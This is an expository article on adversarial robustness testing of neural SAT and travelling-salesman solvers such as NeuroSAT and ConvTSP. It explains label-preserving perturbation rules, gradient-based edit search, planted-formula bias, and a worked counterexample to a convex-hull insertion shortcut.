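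An efficient edit can also become inefficient when repeated. Eliminating a variable v means resolving every clause that contains v with every clause that contains its negation, then replacing both groups with the results. If each group has ten clauses, up to 100 new clauses replace the original 20. Duan and colleagues eliminate only a small, fixed number of variables, so their edit runs in polynomial time. Eliminating every variable would decide whether the formula is satisfiable, so the edit would amount to running a solver.

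### What the budget measures

In an image attack, the budget has to be small for the original label to remain believable. A sound perturbation model doesn't need this limit because the label is proven correct. Any collection of clauses is a SAT formula and any set of points is a travelling salesman instance, so even a heavily altered instance is a valid problem with a correct answer. Geisler and colleagues therefore interpret the budget as the severity of a possible distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the instances the network is used on. Their argument that a solver can be both accurate and robust also starts from the guarantee that the labels are correct.

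Zhou and colleagues see no benefit in restricting routing attacks to imperceptible changes, since a small change to one customer can produce a completely different best tour. Small budgets are still useful for diagnosis. Changing 5% of a formula's literals roughly preserves its size and proportions, so a failure suggests that the network depends on something fragile. If the attacker may rewrite most of the formula, a failure may show only that the network does poorly on an unfamiliar kind of formula. The random baseline helps to separate these cases, because if random edits of the same size do little harm, the amount of change alone cannot explain why the attack succeeds.

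Budgets for different problems are hard to compare. Adding five points to the 20-city maps that Geisler and colleagues used to attack ConvTSP increases the number of cities by a quarter, though it may sound like a smaller change than changing 5% of the literals in a SAT formula.

### Several solutions, and solutions that move

A formula or map can have several optimal solutions, while the attacker usually knows only one. The small formula in the introduction has five satisfying assignments. If the loss measured how far the network's assignment was from the stored one, it would penalise the network for finding any of the other four. A loss based on the quality of the solution avoids this. All shortest tours of a map have the same length, so a loss that depends only on length has the same value for each of them. For formulas, the loss can use the number of unsatisfied clauses, which is zero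 for every satisfying assignment.

The correct solution can also change during the attack. Once the attacker adds a city, the old tour no longer visits every city, and moving that city changes the length of the best tour. Suppose the best tour had length 5.0, the new city raises the optimum to 5.2, and the network returns a tour of length 5.46. The optimality gap is 5%. Measured against the old optimum, it would be 9.2%, which wrongly counts the increase in the optimum as the network's error. The attack therefore has to apply h at each step and compare the network's tour with the updated optimum.

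Geisler and colleagues could not use the gap to guide their attack on ConvTSP because they found it hard to compute useful gradients through the decoding step, which turns the model's edge probabilities into a tour. They instead maximised the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the probabilities match the edges of one known best tour. This brings back part of the problem with multiple solutions, because a tour can share few edges with the best one and be almost as short. They guarded against this by reporting the gap of the final tour, so a high cross-entropy alone does not count as a failure. However, an attack guided by the gap might have found maps on which ConvTSP did worse.

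A network that answers only yes or no avoids most of these complications, because the attacker only needs to know the correct answer for the perturbed instance. For DTSP, a network that predicts whether a tour no longer than a target length exists, Geisler and colleagues changed the target along with the map so that the correct answer stayed the same.

### Ways of keeping track of the answer

Attacks on neural solvers differ mainly in how much they establish about the new answer:

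| What happens to the answer | Example | What the attacker knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays the same | Delete one of several literals in a clause of an unsatisfiable formula | The formula is still unsatisfiable |
| The solution changes predictably | Add a city where the best tour must visit it between two known neighbours | The new best tour and its length |
| Only a bound remains | Make one road cheaper | The best tour costs no more than before |
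| The instance is renamed or reordered | Swap two variable names, or list the cities in another order | The old solution, with the same renaming |
| A solver relabels the instance | Move any city anywhere | Whatever the solver returns |

A perturbation can also change the label predictably. For example, adding the introduction's four contradictory clauses on two variables makes any formula unsatisfiable. Geisler and colleagues mention predictable label changes but keep labels constant in their attacks.

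Renaming needs almost no computation, but it can expose only networks whose output, unlike NeuroSAT's, depends on names or order.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, alter an instance in ways that cannot make its optimum worse, and count the attack as successful if the solver's solution gets worse. The gap between that solution and the optimum must then have grown, although this bound on the optimum does not show how large the gap is.

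Relabelling with a solver allows any edit, but the labels are only as accurate as the solver. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack networks for problems with competing objectives, such as tours that must balance two kinds of cost. Their attacker changes the input by gradient steps without tracking the best solution. They then compare the network's trade-offs with those from a conventional method, which serves as the reference. On one problem, choosing items to pack within a weight limit, some of the gaps were about −3%, which means that the networks beat the reference and the reference could not have been optimal.

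Researchers accept this uncertainty because sound and efficient rules are hard to find for more complicated problems. Zhou and colleagues chose a more general attack for their main experiments, partly because they saw no easy way to extend the rule for adding cities to problems where delivery vans have limited capacity. In those problems, one new customer can overload a van and force changes to several routes.

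### What a sound attack can test

When a network gives the wrong answer to a soundly perturbed instance, the error is certain. Correct answers are less conclusive, even about instances close to the original, because the attacker checks only a small fraction of them.

Geisler and colleagues call adversarial robustness a local generalisation property because it concerns instances close to ones with known answers. An attack can still create instances that the training generator never produces. For example, NeuroSAT's generator never makes a formula with two separate contradictions, but an attacker may add clauses that form a second one.

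No efficient and sound attack can produce every formula unless NP = coNP. An attack that edits a fixed set of solved formulas is an efficient sampler, so by the theorem of Yehuda and colleagues it must miss some unsatisfiable formulas. A network could answer correctly on every formula the attack can produce and still fail on the ones it misses.

### Hard-example mining and robust optimisation

Hard-example mining also looks for instances that are hard for a network, but it selects them from existing data. One could enlarge the data with random sound edits and then pick the hardest results, but random edits rarely find the weak points that an attack can find using the network's gradients. For satisfiable formulas with a budget of 5% of the literals, Geisler and colleagues needed an average of 9,532 random versions to reach the same loss as their attack, even with the count capped at 20,000.

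Robust optimisation, a field of operations research, aims to find a single solution that remains feasible for every value the uncertain data might take within a given set (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*). For example, a courier who does not know the day's traffic might want one route that meets every deadline under any plausible travel times. In an adversarial attack, the solver instead receives the actual travel times and must find the best route for them, so each altered instance has its own correct answer.

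Robust optimisation also has a "budget of uncertainty", which limits how far the data may deviate in total. A larger budget makes the chosen solution more conservative and usually worsens its objective value. In an attack, a larger budget gives the attacker more ways to make the solver fail, but the solver still has to find the best answer to the instance it is given.

Lu and colleagues also distinguish their work from robust optimisation, which they describe as optimising an expected score under a known distribution. That description is closer to what Bertsimas and colleagues call stochastic optimisation. Adversarial training is closer to robust optimisation than an attack is, because it seeks one set of network parameters that works well across all the permitted alterations.

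## Changing a SAT formula while keeping its answer

Geisler and colleagues attack NeuroSAT with three rules for editing formulas, which they call SAT, DEL and ADC. The SAT rule applies to satisfiable formulas. DEL, which deletes literals, and ADC, which adds clauses, apply to unsatisfiable ones. All three rules are sound and efficient, and their proofs depend on how an edit changes the set of solutions. A clause needs only one true literal, so an extra literal gives it another way to be true, while an extra clause adds a condition that every solution must meet.

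| Edit | Effect on the set of solutions | Always safe if the formula is |
|---|---|---|
| Add a literal to a clause | Can only grow | Satisfiable |
| Delete a literal, leaving at least one in the clause | Can only shrink | Unsatisfiable |
| Add a clause | Can only shrink | Unsatisfiable |
| Delete a clause | Can only grow | Satisfiable |

An unsatisfiable formula has no solutions, so an edit that only removes solutions cannot change its answer. Such an edit also keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable if at least one solution remains.

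### The rule for satisfiable formulas

The attacker starts with a satisfying assignment Y, which a conventional solver found when it labelled the formula. Under the SAT rule, the attacker may add or delete literals in any clause, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that Y makes true. Y then still satisfies every clause, so the changed formula is still satisfiable.

For the introduction's formula, (v1 or v2 or not v3) and (v1 or v3), suppose Y makes v1 and v2 true and v3 false. All three literals in the longer clause are then true, but only v1 is true in the shorter one. The attacker may therefore delete v1 and "not v3" from the longer clause, add "not v1" to it, and delete v3 from the shorter clause. The result, (not v1 or v2) and (v1), has two solutions, including Y, while the original had five.

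The rule excludes some harmless edits. For example, it does not allow the attacker to delete v1 from (v1 or v3), because Y makes v3 false. The deletion would give (v1 or v2 or not v3) and (v3), which is still satisfiable with all three variables true. But the attacker would have to look for a new solution to find that out, which could mean running a solver if the formula is large.

The rule also forbids the edit that would turn the satisfiable formula in a NeuroSAT training pair into the unsatisfiable one. The literal that was negated to make the formula satisfiable is the only true one in the last clause, whichever solution the attacker knows, so the attacker may not flip it back. The attacker could still delete it after adding another true literal to the clause.

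### The rules for unsatisfiable formulas

Under DEL, the attacker may delete any literals from an unsatisfiable formula as long as each clause keeps at least one. The formula stays unsatisfiable because an assignment that satisfied the shortened version would make at least one literal true in every clause. Those literals were also in the original clauses, so the same assignment would satisfy the original formula, which is impossible.

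The requirement to keep one literal exists because Geisler and colleagues count an empty clause as true. Emptying a clause therefore has the same effect as deleting it, which can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Logicians normally count an empty clause as false, since it contains nothing that could make it true, so any formula with an empty clause is unsatisfiable.

The four-clause contradiction from the introduction shows why deletions are safe here and additions are not:

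(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b).

Deleting b from (a or b) leaves the clause (a), which forces a to be true. Then (not a or b) forces b to be true and (not a or not b) forces b to be false, so the formula is still unsatisfiable. If the attacker instead adds a new variable c to make the clause (a or b or c), the formula becomes satisfiable with a and b false and c true. Removing both literals from (a or b) would also make the formula satisfiable under Geisler and colleagues' convention, because the other three clauses are true when a and b are both false.

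No new literal can be safely added to any clause of this formula. Each clause rules out exactly one of the four assignments to a and b, and adding any literal not already in the clause would allow that assignment.

In ADC, the attacker may add, remove or change whole clauses as long as the formula keeps an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of clauses that can't all be satisfied at once. The altered formula is then unsatisfiable too, because any assignment that satisfied it would also have to satisfy the core. If the four clauses above are part of a formula with 200 clauses, the attacker can keep those four and rewrite the other 196.

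The attacker has to know a core to remove or change existing clauses while keeping the formula's answer. A conventional solver can supply one by recording which clauses it used to reach a contradiction. An attacker who only adds clauses does not need to find a core, because the original formula remains intact and serves as one.

The attacker can also combine the two rules, deleting literals inside the core and rewriting everything outside it.

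### Which satisfiable formulas the attacker can reach

With no limit on the number of edits, the SAT rule lets the attacker turn a formula into any other that has the same number of clauses and shares the solution Y. The attacker first adds the literals of each target clause to the corresponding original clause, then deletes the literals that are not in the target clause. Every clause contains a literal that is true under Y at each stage, because Y satisfies both formulas.

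From this starting point, a generator can only produce formulas that the assignment Y satisfies, but it can choose a different Y each time. This is the planted-assignment method from the section on biased training data, which can produce every satisfiable formula, though some more often than others.

*Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions* (2008) treats planting as choosing a pair made up of a formula and one of its solutions. When the number and length of clauses are fixed, every pair is equally likely. A formula with eight solutions belongs to eight pairs, so planting produces it eight times as often as a formula with one solution.

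The smallest interesting case is formulas with two variables and three clauses, where every clause contains both variables and clauses may repeat. There are 64 such formulas, and all are satisfiable because each clause rules out only one of the four assignments.

| Number of solutions | Number of formulas | Share if all formulas are equally likely | Share under planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 37.5% | 22.2% |
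| 2 | 36 | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.3% | 11.1% |

In larger formulas, the extra solutions also tend to lie near the planted one. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, calculated how many solutions to expect at each distance from it. An assignment that agrees with the planted one on a fraction α of the variables satisfies a random planted clause of length k with probability

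1 − (1 − α^k) / (2^k − 1).

For 3-SAT this is 87.5% when the two assignments agree on half the variables and about 91.7% when they agree on three quarters. This small difference compounds because an assignment has to satisfy every clause. With 40 variables and 170 clauses, an assignment that agrees on 30 variables is roughly 3,000 times as likely to be a solution as one that agrees on 20. About 160 times as many assignments agree on 20 variables as on 30, but the expected number of solutions is still about 19 times higher at 30.

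Counting literals also gives a useful hint about the planted solution. Planting excludes only one of the eight patterns of true and false in a three-literal clause, the one in which all three literals are false. The remaining seven patterns contain 21 literals, of which 12 are true. A variable therefore tends to appear more often in the form that the planted solution makes true. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, give this as the reason planted formulas tend to be easy.

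How much easier planted formulas are depends on the method. Achlioptas and colleagues found them much easier than ordinary satisfiable formulas for WalkSAT, a local search that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in some unsatisfied clause. Planted formulas are barely easier for a simpler procedure that makes a random literal true, follows any forced consequences, and never undoes a choice. This procedure works with reasonable probability up to 2.667 clauses per variable on random 3-SAT and up to 2.679 on planted formulas.

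Researchers have tried to remove the hint. Achlioptas and colleagues planted an assignment together with its opposite, so that every clause must contain both a true and a false literal and the hints toward the two assignments cancel. In their experiments with two complete and two incomplete solvers, the resulting formulas were about as hard as random formulas with nothing planted. Jia and colleagues later found that WalkSAT solves these planted formulas in polynomial time. They proposed multiplying a clause's probability by a factor q, less than 1, for each true literal it contains. For 3-SAT, the true and false literals balance when q is about 0.618, and with a smaller q most literals are false under the planted solution.

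Planted formulas can also be misleading only up to a limit. Planting under-represents formulas with a single solution the most, by a factor equal to the average number of solutions per satisfiable formula. An algorithm's error rate on uniformly random satisfiable formulas is therefore at most that factor times its error rate on planted ones. If the average were 200, an algorithm that failed on one planted formula in a million would fail on at most one in 5,000 uniformly random satisfiable formulas. Lincoln and Yedidia (2019), in *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability*, use a result of this kind to analyse a search algorithm on planted formulas, where the mathematics is simpler, and then extend the guarantee to random ones. The bound doesn't help with neural solvers, because even a 1% error rate multiplied by 200 is more than 100%.

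Geisler and colleagues' attack has little of this bias, since it starts from formulas that a solver labelled and changes only a small part of each. But the SAT rule lets an attacker imitate Jia and colleagues' deceptive formulas. In any clause with several true literals, the attacker may delete all but one and add false ones, so that a larger share of the formula's literals disagree with Y.

### Which unsatisfiable formulas stay out of reach

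No efficient rule can reach every unsatisfiable formula unless NP = coNP, as Yehuda and colleagues showed for samplers in general. The resolution step from the previous section shows which unsatisfiable formulas DEL and ADC miss.

Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, a chain of resolution steps that ends in a contradiction. In the four-clause example, resolving (a or b) with (a or not b) gives (a), and resolving the other two clauses gives (not a), which contradicts (a).

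An attacker who uses DEL and ADC, and keeps a known core, cannot make the shortest refutation of that core any longer:

1. Adding clauses, or changing clauses outside the core, leaves every step of the old refutation valid.
2. Deleting a literal from a core clause leaves a shorter clause, and the later steps can use the shorter clause in place of the longer one.
3. If the deleted literal was the one that a step was going to eliminate, that step is no longer needed.

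In the example, deleting b from (a or b) produces (a) directly, so one of the resolution steps disappears.

The edits can therefore make an unsatisfiable formula easier to refute but not harder. To reach an unsatisfiable formula that has only long refutations, the attacker has to start from another such formula that someone has already shown to be unsatisfiable. The SAT rule has no such restriction, because the attacker can add and delete literals equally freely and the certificate, Y, never gets longer.

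### Searching for harmful edits

A formula with 40 variables has 80 possible literals and, in NeuroSAT's data, almost 200 clauses. Each literal can be present in or absent from each clause, which gives about 16,000 places, of which about 1,000 are occupied. A budget of 1% of the literals allows ten edits, and there are about 3 × 10^35 ways to choose ten places. Even if the attacker excludes the unsound choices, there are too many left to try them all.

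Gradients offer a shortcut, but they need quantities that can change by small amounts, and a literal is either in a clause or not. The attack therefore treats the connections as if they could be partial. Let M(i,j) be 1 if literal i is in clause j and 0 if it is not. For each place, the attack introduces a number P(i,j) between 0 and 1, the strength of the edit there, and gives the network

M(i,j) + (1 − 2M(i,j)) · P(i,j)

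instead of M(i,j). When P is 0 the connection is unchanged, and when P is 1 it flips from present to absent or the reverse.

NeuroSAT needs no modification to process such an input. In each round, a clause adds up the messages from its literals. Selsam and colleagues compute these sums by multiplying the messages by the table M. If an entry is 0.3, the clause receives 30% of the corresponding literal's message. A clause containing three tenths of a literal has no logical meaning, but the network still produces an output, and the attacker can calculate how changing each entry would affect the loss.

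In outline, the search then works like this:

1. Run the network on the partly edited formula and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every P(i,j).
2. Increase the strengths that would raise the loss and reduce those that would lower it.
3. Bring every strength back into the range from 0 to 1. If their total exceeds the budget, reduce them until it does not.
4. Repeat these steps, then treat each strength as a probability and draw several sets of whole edits from them.
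5. Among the drawn sets that respect the budget and the rule, keep the one with the highest loss.

The rules determine which entries can change. Under DEL, the search can only delete existing literals. Under ADC, the original clauses can stay fixed while the search fills in the new ones. Under the SAT rule, the search can both add and delete literals, but each clause must end up with at least one literal that is true under Y.

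Only the final sampling step produces real formulas, and the edits can lose some of their effect there. For example, two half-strength edits may raise the loss together, even though neither raises it much when made in full. Drawing many samples and testing each one on the network reduces this problem. The reported results are for real formulas with known answers.

### What the attack did to NeuroSAT

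On unaltered satisfiable formulas, Geisler and colleagues' NeuroSAT was right 79% of the time. An attack with a single gradient step reduced its accuracy to 26%, while random permitted edits of the same size reduced it to 74%. The amount of change therefore explains about 5 of the 53 percentage points lost, and the choice of edits explains the rest.

Accuracy on satisfiable formulas, also called recall, fell below 50% when the attacker altered 0.2% of the literals, or two edits in a formula with about 1,000 literals. An edit adds or removes one literal in one clause, so moving a literal from one clause to another takes two edits. The altered formula has the same variables, the same number of clauses and almost exactly the same statistics as the original, and Y still satisfies it.

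Geisler and colleagues also counted how many random versions of a formula they had to draw before one raised the loss as much as the attack did. The average was 1,257 with a budget of 1% of the literals, compared with the 9,532 already mentioned for 5%. They stopped at 20,000 draws, so the true averages may be higher.

These counts give a rough idea of how common the harmful edits are. At the 1% budget, something like one random version in a thousand was as damaging as the optimised one. Ordinary testing could miss edits that rare, but one in a thousand of 10^35 possibilities is still a very large number. The counts also underestimate how common harmful edits are, because a random version can make the network give the wrong answer without matching the attack's loss. The attack takes a few hundred steps, each needing more computation than one run of the network, so it may not save much computation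 over random search at the smaller budget, though its advantage grows with the budget.

NeuroSAT resisted better on unsatisfiable formulas. DEL made it answer "satisfiable" in about 30% of cases.

In the ADC attack, Geisler and colleagues added 25% more clauses, a much larger change than the 5% budget for literal edits allows. A 40-variable formula would go from about 200 clauses to 250, and at a little over four literals each, the new clauses would contain some 210 literals. The budget for literal edits allows no more than about 50. NeuroSAT's training data also contained no such formulas, because its generator stops at the first clause that makes a formula unsatisfiable.

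However, the extra clauses should make the right answer easier to guess. NeuroSAT's generator stops close to the threshold at which random formulas become unsatisfiable, and adding a quarter more clauses puts a formula well past it. A network that only counted clauses per variable would resist ADC completely. An error under ADC is still a definite error, but it is evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar formulas more than of its sensitivity to small edits.

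### Why satisfiable formulas are the easier target

NeuroSAT was already biased toward predicting "unsatisfiable" before any attack. Selsam and colleagues found that it makes this prediction by default, never with high confidence, and switches to "satisfiable" only when its search appears to succeed.

An attacker can fool such a network on a satisfiable formula just by keeping its search from succeeding within 26 rounds. When Selsam and colleagues tried the network on satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in the usual number of rounds and 25% in four times as many. An edit that slows the search a little could therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even if the network could still find a solution with more rounds.

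Unsatisfiable formulas are harder to attack, because the attacker has to make the network answer "satisfiable" when no solution exists. DEL would never work if NeuroSAT gave that answer only after finding a valid assignment. It succeeds in about 30% of cases, so the network's final vote is not a reliable check of the assignment. An earlier sign of this was that the network answered "satisfiable" for 4% of unsatisfiable formulas in Selsam and colleagues' own tests. Every unsatisfiable formula in the training data also has an assignment that breaks only its last clause and is therefore very close to a solution.

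This kind of error is easy to prevent with a check outside the network. The check reads an assignment from the literal embeddings, tests it against the clauses in a single pass, and accepts "satisfiable" only if every clause is satisfied. No edit to an unsatisfiable formula could then produce a wrong answer. Selsam and colleagues' network classified 73% of their satisfiable formulas correctly, and they could extract a valid assignment for 70%, so the check would reject few correct answers. There is no equally fast check for the answer "unsatisfiable", so the errors on satisfiable formulas would remain.

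Likewise, a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is perfectly robust to DEL and ADC, so good accuracy on altered unsatisfiable formulas is not by itself a sign of understanding. The results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas have to be read together.

The SAT rule also gives the attacker more choice than DEL. On a 40-variable formula, DEL offers about 1,000 single edits, all deletions, while the SAT rule offers up to 16,000 additions and deletions. This may explain some of the difference between the classes. Geisler and colleagues could not simply give the attacker the same freedom in both cases, because adding literals to an unsatisfiable formula can make it satisfiable.

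The asymmetry probably comes from what NeuroSAT learned and would not appear in every network with the same design. Selsam and colleagues' second network, trained on formulas with planted contradictions, becomes highly confident when it recognises a contradiction. Its satisfiable training formulas contained near-copies of the same contradictions, differing by one negated literal, and it learned not to treat these as contradictions because they did not match exactly. Deleting a literal from a real contradiction leaves it contradictory but breaks the match, so DEL should be a natural way to make that network wrongly answer "satisfiable".

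### Conventional solvers on the altered formulas

Geisler and colleagues ran two conventional solvers, MiniSAT and Glucose, on unsatisfiable formulas before and after the attacks. Both solvers refuted the DEL and ADC versions faster than the originals. This makes NeuroSAT's errors on the altered formulas more surprising than if those formulas were harder for every method.

This fits the argument about refutations. A conventional solver alternates between guessing a variable's value and working out which other values that guess forces, which is called unit propagation. In the four-clause example, it must guess a value for a, find that both values of b fail, and then try the other value of a. After the attacker deletes b from (a or b), the remaining clause (a) forces a to be true, and the solver reaches a contradiction without guessing. Each literal that DEL removes brings a clause closer to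 forcing a value, and each clause that ADC adds may force more values.

The argument does not guarantee a faster run, because the solver may not find a short refutation even when one exists, and extra clauses take time to process. In the measured runs, these drawbacks did not outweigh the benefit. The original formulas were not difficult for conventional solvers. Selsam and colleagues report that MiniSAT needs almost ten backjumps (each undoing several guesses at once) and a little over a hundred unit propagations on an average 40-variable formula.

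The formulas on which DEL misleads NeuroSAT are therefore hard for that network in particular. The edits make a formula harder for NeuroSAT while reducing the work for a conventional solver, so the two must rely on different properties of the formula.

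## Adding points to a tour while keeping it optimal

Geisler and colleagues attack neural travelling salesman solvers by adding cities to a map, so they need a rule that turns the old shortest tour into the new one. Archetti, Bertazzi and Speranza proved in *Reoptimizing the traveling salesman problem* (2003) that no efficient rule can do this for every new city unless P = NP.

Cheapest insertion, the obvious method, keeps the old tour and puts the new city between the two consecutive cities where it adds the least length. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, the result is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest tour, and Archetti and colleagues showed that this bound can't be lowered. A reference tour that may be 50% too long is too inaccurate for measuring gaps of 1% or 2%. Geisler and colleagues therefore identify new cities for which cheapest insertion provably gives the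 shortest tour, and let the attacker add only those. Of the three attacks on routing networks that Zhou and colleagues review, only this one supplies the new shortest tour. The other two move cities or lower travel costs without computing the new solution.

### The insertion rule

Write d(A,B) for the distance between cities A and B. Placing a new city Z between them replaces the direct trip with a detour, and the insertion cost is the extra length:

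d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) − d(A,B).

For every pair of cities, including those that are not neighbours on the tour, the attacker computes the extra distance of travelling via Z instead of directly. A map of 20 cities has 190 pairs, but only 20 are edges of the tour. If the pair with the smallest extra distance is an edge P–Q of a shortest tour, then inserting Z between P and Q gives a shortest tour of the enlarged map.

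The proof compares this tour with any other:

1. Take any tour of the enlarged map, and let R and S be the neighbours of Z on it.
2. Remove Z and join R directly to S. This leaves a tour of the original cities, which is at least as long as their shortest tour.
3. Putting Z back adds the insertion cost of the pair R–S. That is at least the cost of P–Q, because P–Q is the cheapest pair.
4. The tour is therefore at least as long as the old shortest tour plus the cost of P–Q, which is exactly the length of the tour that the rule gives.

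The test has to include pairs that are not neighbours on the old tour because the best tour of the enlarged map might visit the old cities in a different order, so R and S could be any two of them. The proof uses no geometry, so it also works for a table of road distances. If several pairs tie for the minimum and one of them is a tour edge, the rule still gives a shortest tour, though there may be others of the same length.

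Four cities at (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), the corners of a square, make a simple example. The shortest tour goes round the outside and has length 4. The table gives the insertion costs for two possible new cities.

| Pair | Z = (0.5, 0.1) | Z = (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom side | 0.0198 | 0.2806 |
| Left or right side | 0.5395 | 0.4213 |
| Top side | 1.0591 | 0.5620 |
| Either diagonal | 0.1253 | 0.0071 |

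Inserting Z = (0.5, 0.1) adds the least length between the two ends of the bottom side, which is on the tour. The new shortest tour therefore replaces that side with a slight detour through Z and has length 4.0198.

The point Z = (0.5, 0.4) fails the test. It lies close to the centre of the square, so inserting it between opposite corners adds only 0.0071 to the length, but the diagonals are not on the tour. The best tour of the five points still inserts Z into the bottom side, for a length of 4.2806. To insert Z into a diagonal, a tour must already include that diagonal, and the shortest such tour of the four corners has length 4.828. The test ignores this extra length because it only compares pairs. It can therefore reject points for which cheapest insertion would have given the right answer, but it never accepts one for which the answer is wrong.

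For points in the plane, the positions of Z with a given insertion cost between A and B form an ellipse around the line from A to B. A point on the line has an insertion cost of zero, so points on the tour always pass. The permitted region therefore includes a band around the tour, which narrows wherever the line between two other cities comes close. Halfway along the bottom of the square, the band reaches about 0.19 into the interior. On a map of 20 cities, the lines between the 170 pairs of cities that the tour does not join directly criss-cross the interior, so the attacker has to stay close to the tour.

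### Starting from a tour that is not optimal

The second step of the proof assumes that the old tour is optimal. A fast heuristic may produce a tour that looks good but is not optimal, and the insertion test cannot detect this.

Suppose the attacker starts from the wrong tour of the square, one that uses both diagonals and two opposite sides and has length 4.828. Inserting Z = (0.5, 0.4) between two corners adds the least length when the corners are diagonally opposite, and the diagonals are now edges of the starting tour. Z therefore passes the test, although it failed with the correct tour. The resulting tour has length 4.836, while the best has length 4.281.

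If the starting tour is longer than the optimum by e, the new tour is longer than the new optimum by at most e, because the same proof works with e subtracted from the bound. In the square, the excess falls from 0.828 to 0.555. A nearly optimal starting tour would therefore give a nearly optimal reference. Concorde avoids this error because it proves that its tours are optimal.

### Adding several points

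Geisler and colleagues add several cities by applying the rule repeatedly. After a city passes the test, it joins the map, and the test for the next city includes every pair that contains it. Adding five cities to a map of 20 requires checking 1,160 pairs in total, which is a trivial amount of computation.

The attacker has to test each new city against the current map, including the cities already added. On the square with only its four corners, the point (0.5, 0.15) passes because inserting it adds 0.044 to the length of the bottom side and 0.094 to the length of a diagonal. If the attacker has already added (0.5, 0.1), the same point fails because inserting it between that city and one of the top corners would add only 0.007, and those two cities are not neighbours on the tour.

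The order in which points are added can also matter. An attacker who adds (0.5, 0.19) to the square can then add (0.25, 0.095), which adds no length because it lies halfway between the corner (0,0) and the first new city. In the opposite order, (0.25, 0.095) passes the test but (0.5, 0.19) fails. Inserting (0.5, 0.19) at its best place on the tour adds 0.0463, while inserting it between the other new city and the corner (1,1), which are not neighbours on the tour, would add only 0.0440. Both orders give the same six points and the same shortest tour, but the test proves that the tour is shortest only in the first order.

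### The convex hull shortcut

The full test rejects many harmless points, such as (0.5, 0.4). Geisler and colleagues add a corollary that lets the attacker skip some pairs of cities, which makes the test faster and, more importantly, permits more points. The attacker may skip any two cities that are non-adjacent corners of the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the cities.

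The idea comes from the fact that a shortest tour in the plane never crosses itself, unless all the cities lie on one line. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) credits this result to Flood in 1956. A shortest tour also visits the cities on the convex hull in their order around the hull, though it may visit interior cities in between.

Now suppose that Z is inside the hull. Adding Z doesn't change the hull, so the new shortest tour must still visit the hull's corners in order. If both neighbours of Z on that tour are corners of the hull, they must be next to each other on it, because the tour visits no other corner between them. The attacker can therefore safely leave pairs of non-adjacent corners out of the test. In the square, this removes both diagonals. Of the remaining pairs, the bottom side adds the least length when (0.5, 0.4) is inserted, so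 the shortcut accepts the point and gives the correct length of 4.2806.

The published corollary, however, does not require Z to be inside the hull, and it can fail when Z is outside. The hull then expands to include Z, and a former corner city may end up in the interior, in which case the new shortest tour no longer has to visit the old corners in their old order.

Five points are enough to produce a failure. The original cities are R (0.4, 0.2), M (0.505, 0.201), S (0.6, 0.2) and D (0.5, 0.1), and the new city is Z (0.5, 1). M lies just above the line from R to S, so all four original cities are corners of the hull. Their shortest tour is R–M–S–D, back to R, with length 0.483. The insertion costs are:

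| Pair | Insertion cost | Edge of the old tour | Included in the shortcut's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R–S | 1.412 | No | No |
| R–M | 1.500 | Yes | Yes |
| M–S | 1.510 | Yes | Yes |
| S–D | 1.565 | Yes | Yes |
| D–R | 1.565 | Yes | Yes |
| M–D | 1.598 | No | No |

With R–S and M–D left out, inserting Z between R and M adds the least length. The shortcut accepts Z and gives the tour R–Z–M–S–D, with length 1.983. But the tour R–Z–S–M–D is shorter, with length 1.950. It goes up from R to Z, down to S, and then through M to D. This order can be shorter because Z extends the hull upwards and leaves M in the interior.

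The main rule is unaffected because its test includes the pair R–S. Inserting Z between R and S would add the least length, but they are not adjacent on the tour, so the rule rejects Z. Applying the shortcut only to points inside the hull, and the full test to all others, would fix the problem.

In this example the shortcut's tour is 1.7% too long, but the error can be much larger. With R at (0, 0.2), M at (0.51, 0.21), S at (1, 0.2), D at (0.5, 0.19) and Z at (0.5, 0.8), the shortcut gives a tour of length 2.861, which is 11% longer than the best tour's 2.575.

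Points fall outside the hull fairly often. On average, the hull of 20 random points in a square leaves out about 37% of the square's area, and the hull of 40 leaves out about 23%. An outside point causes an error only if the new shortest tour also uses one of the skipped pairs. It is unknown whether this affected any of the maps in the reported experiments.

The shortcut always gives a real tour, so its length can be too high but never too low. For a network that outputs tours, a reference length that is too high makes the optimality gap look smaller than it is. For a network that decides whether a tour within a target length exists, every "yes" label remains correct, because a target 2% above the length of a real tour is achievable, but "no" labels could be wrong. In the 11% example, a target 2% below the shortcut's length would be 2.804, and a "no" label would be wrong because the tour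 of length 2.575 is shorter than that.

### Moving the added points

The attack adds five points to a map and then moves them to where they do the most harm. Unlike a literal, a city can move by any small amount, so the search needs no fractional edits and every position it tries gives a real map. In outline, it repeats four steps:

1. Work out the current shortest tour from the insertion rule.
2. Run the network and compute how the loss would change if each added point moved slightly.
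3. Move each point a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Test the points again, and repair any that now break the rule.

A point breaks the rule when inserting it between some pair not joined by the tour adds less length than inserting it into any tour edge. The violation is the difference between the least length it adds at a tour edge and the least it adds between any pair. The attack repairs the violation by taking gradient steps that reduce this difference. In the square under the full test, the violation at (0.5, 0.4) is 0.2806 − 0.0071 = 0.2735. It shrinks as the point moves down and reaches zero about 0.19 above the bottom side.

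The budget limits how many points the attacker adds but not how far each one moves. A point may start near one edge of the tour and finish near another, which changes the correct tour. Moving one point can also change the test for the points added after it, so those points must be tested again.

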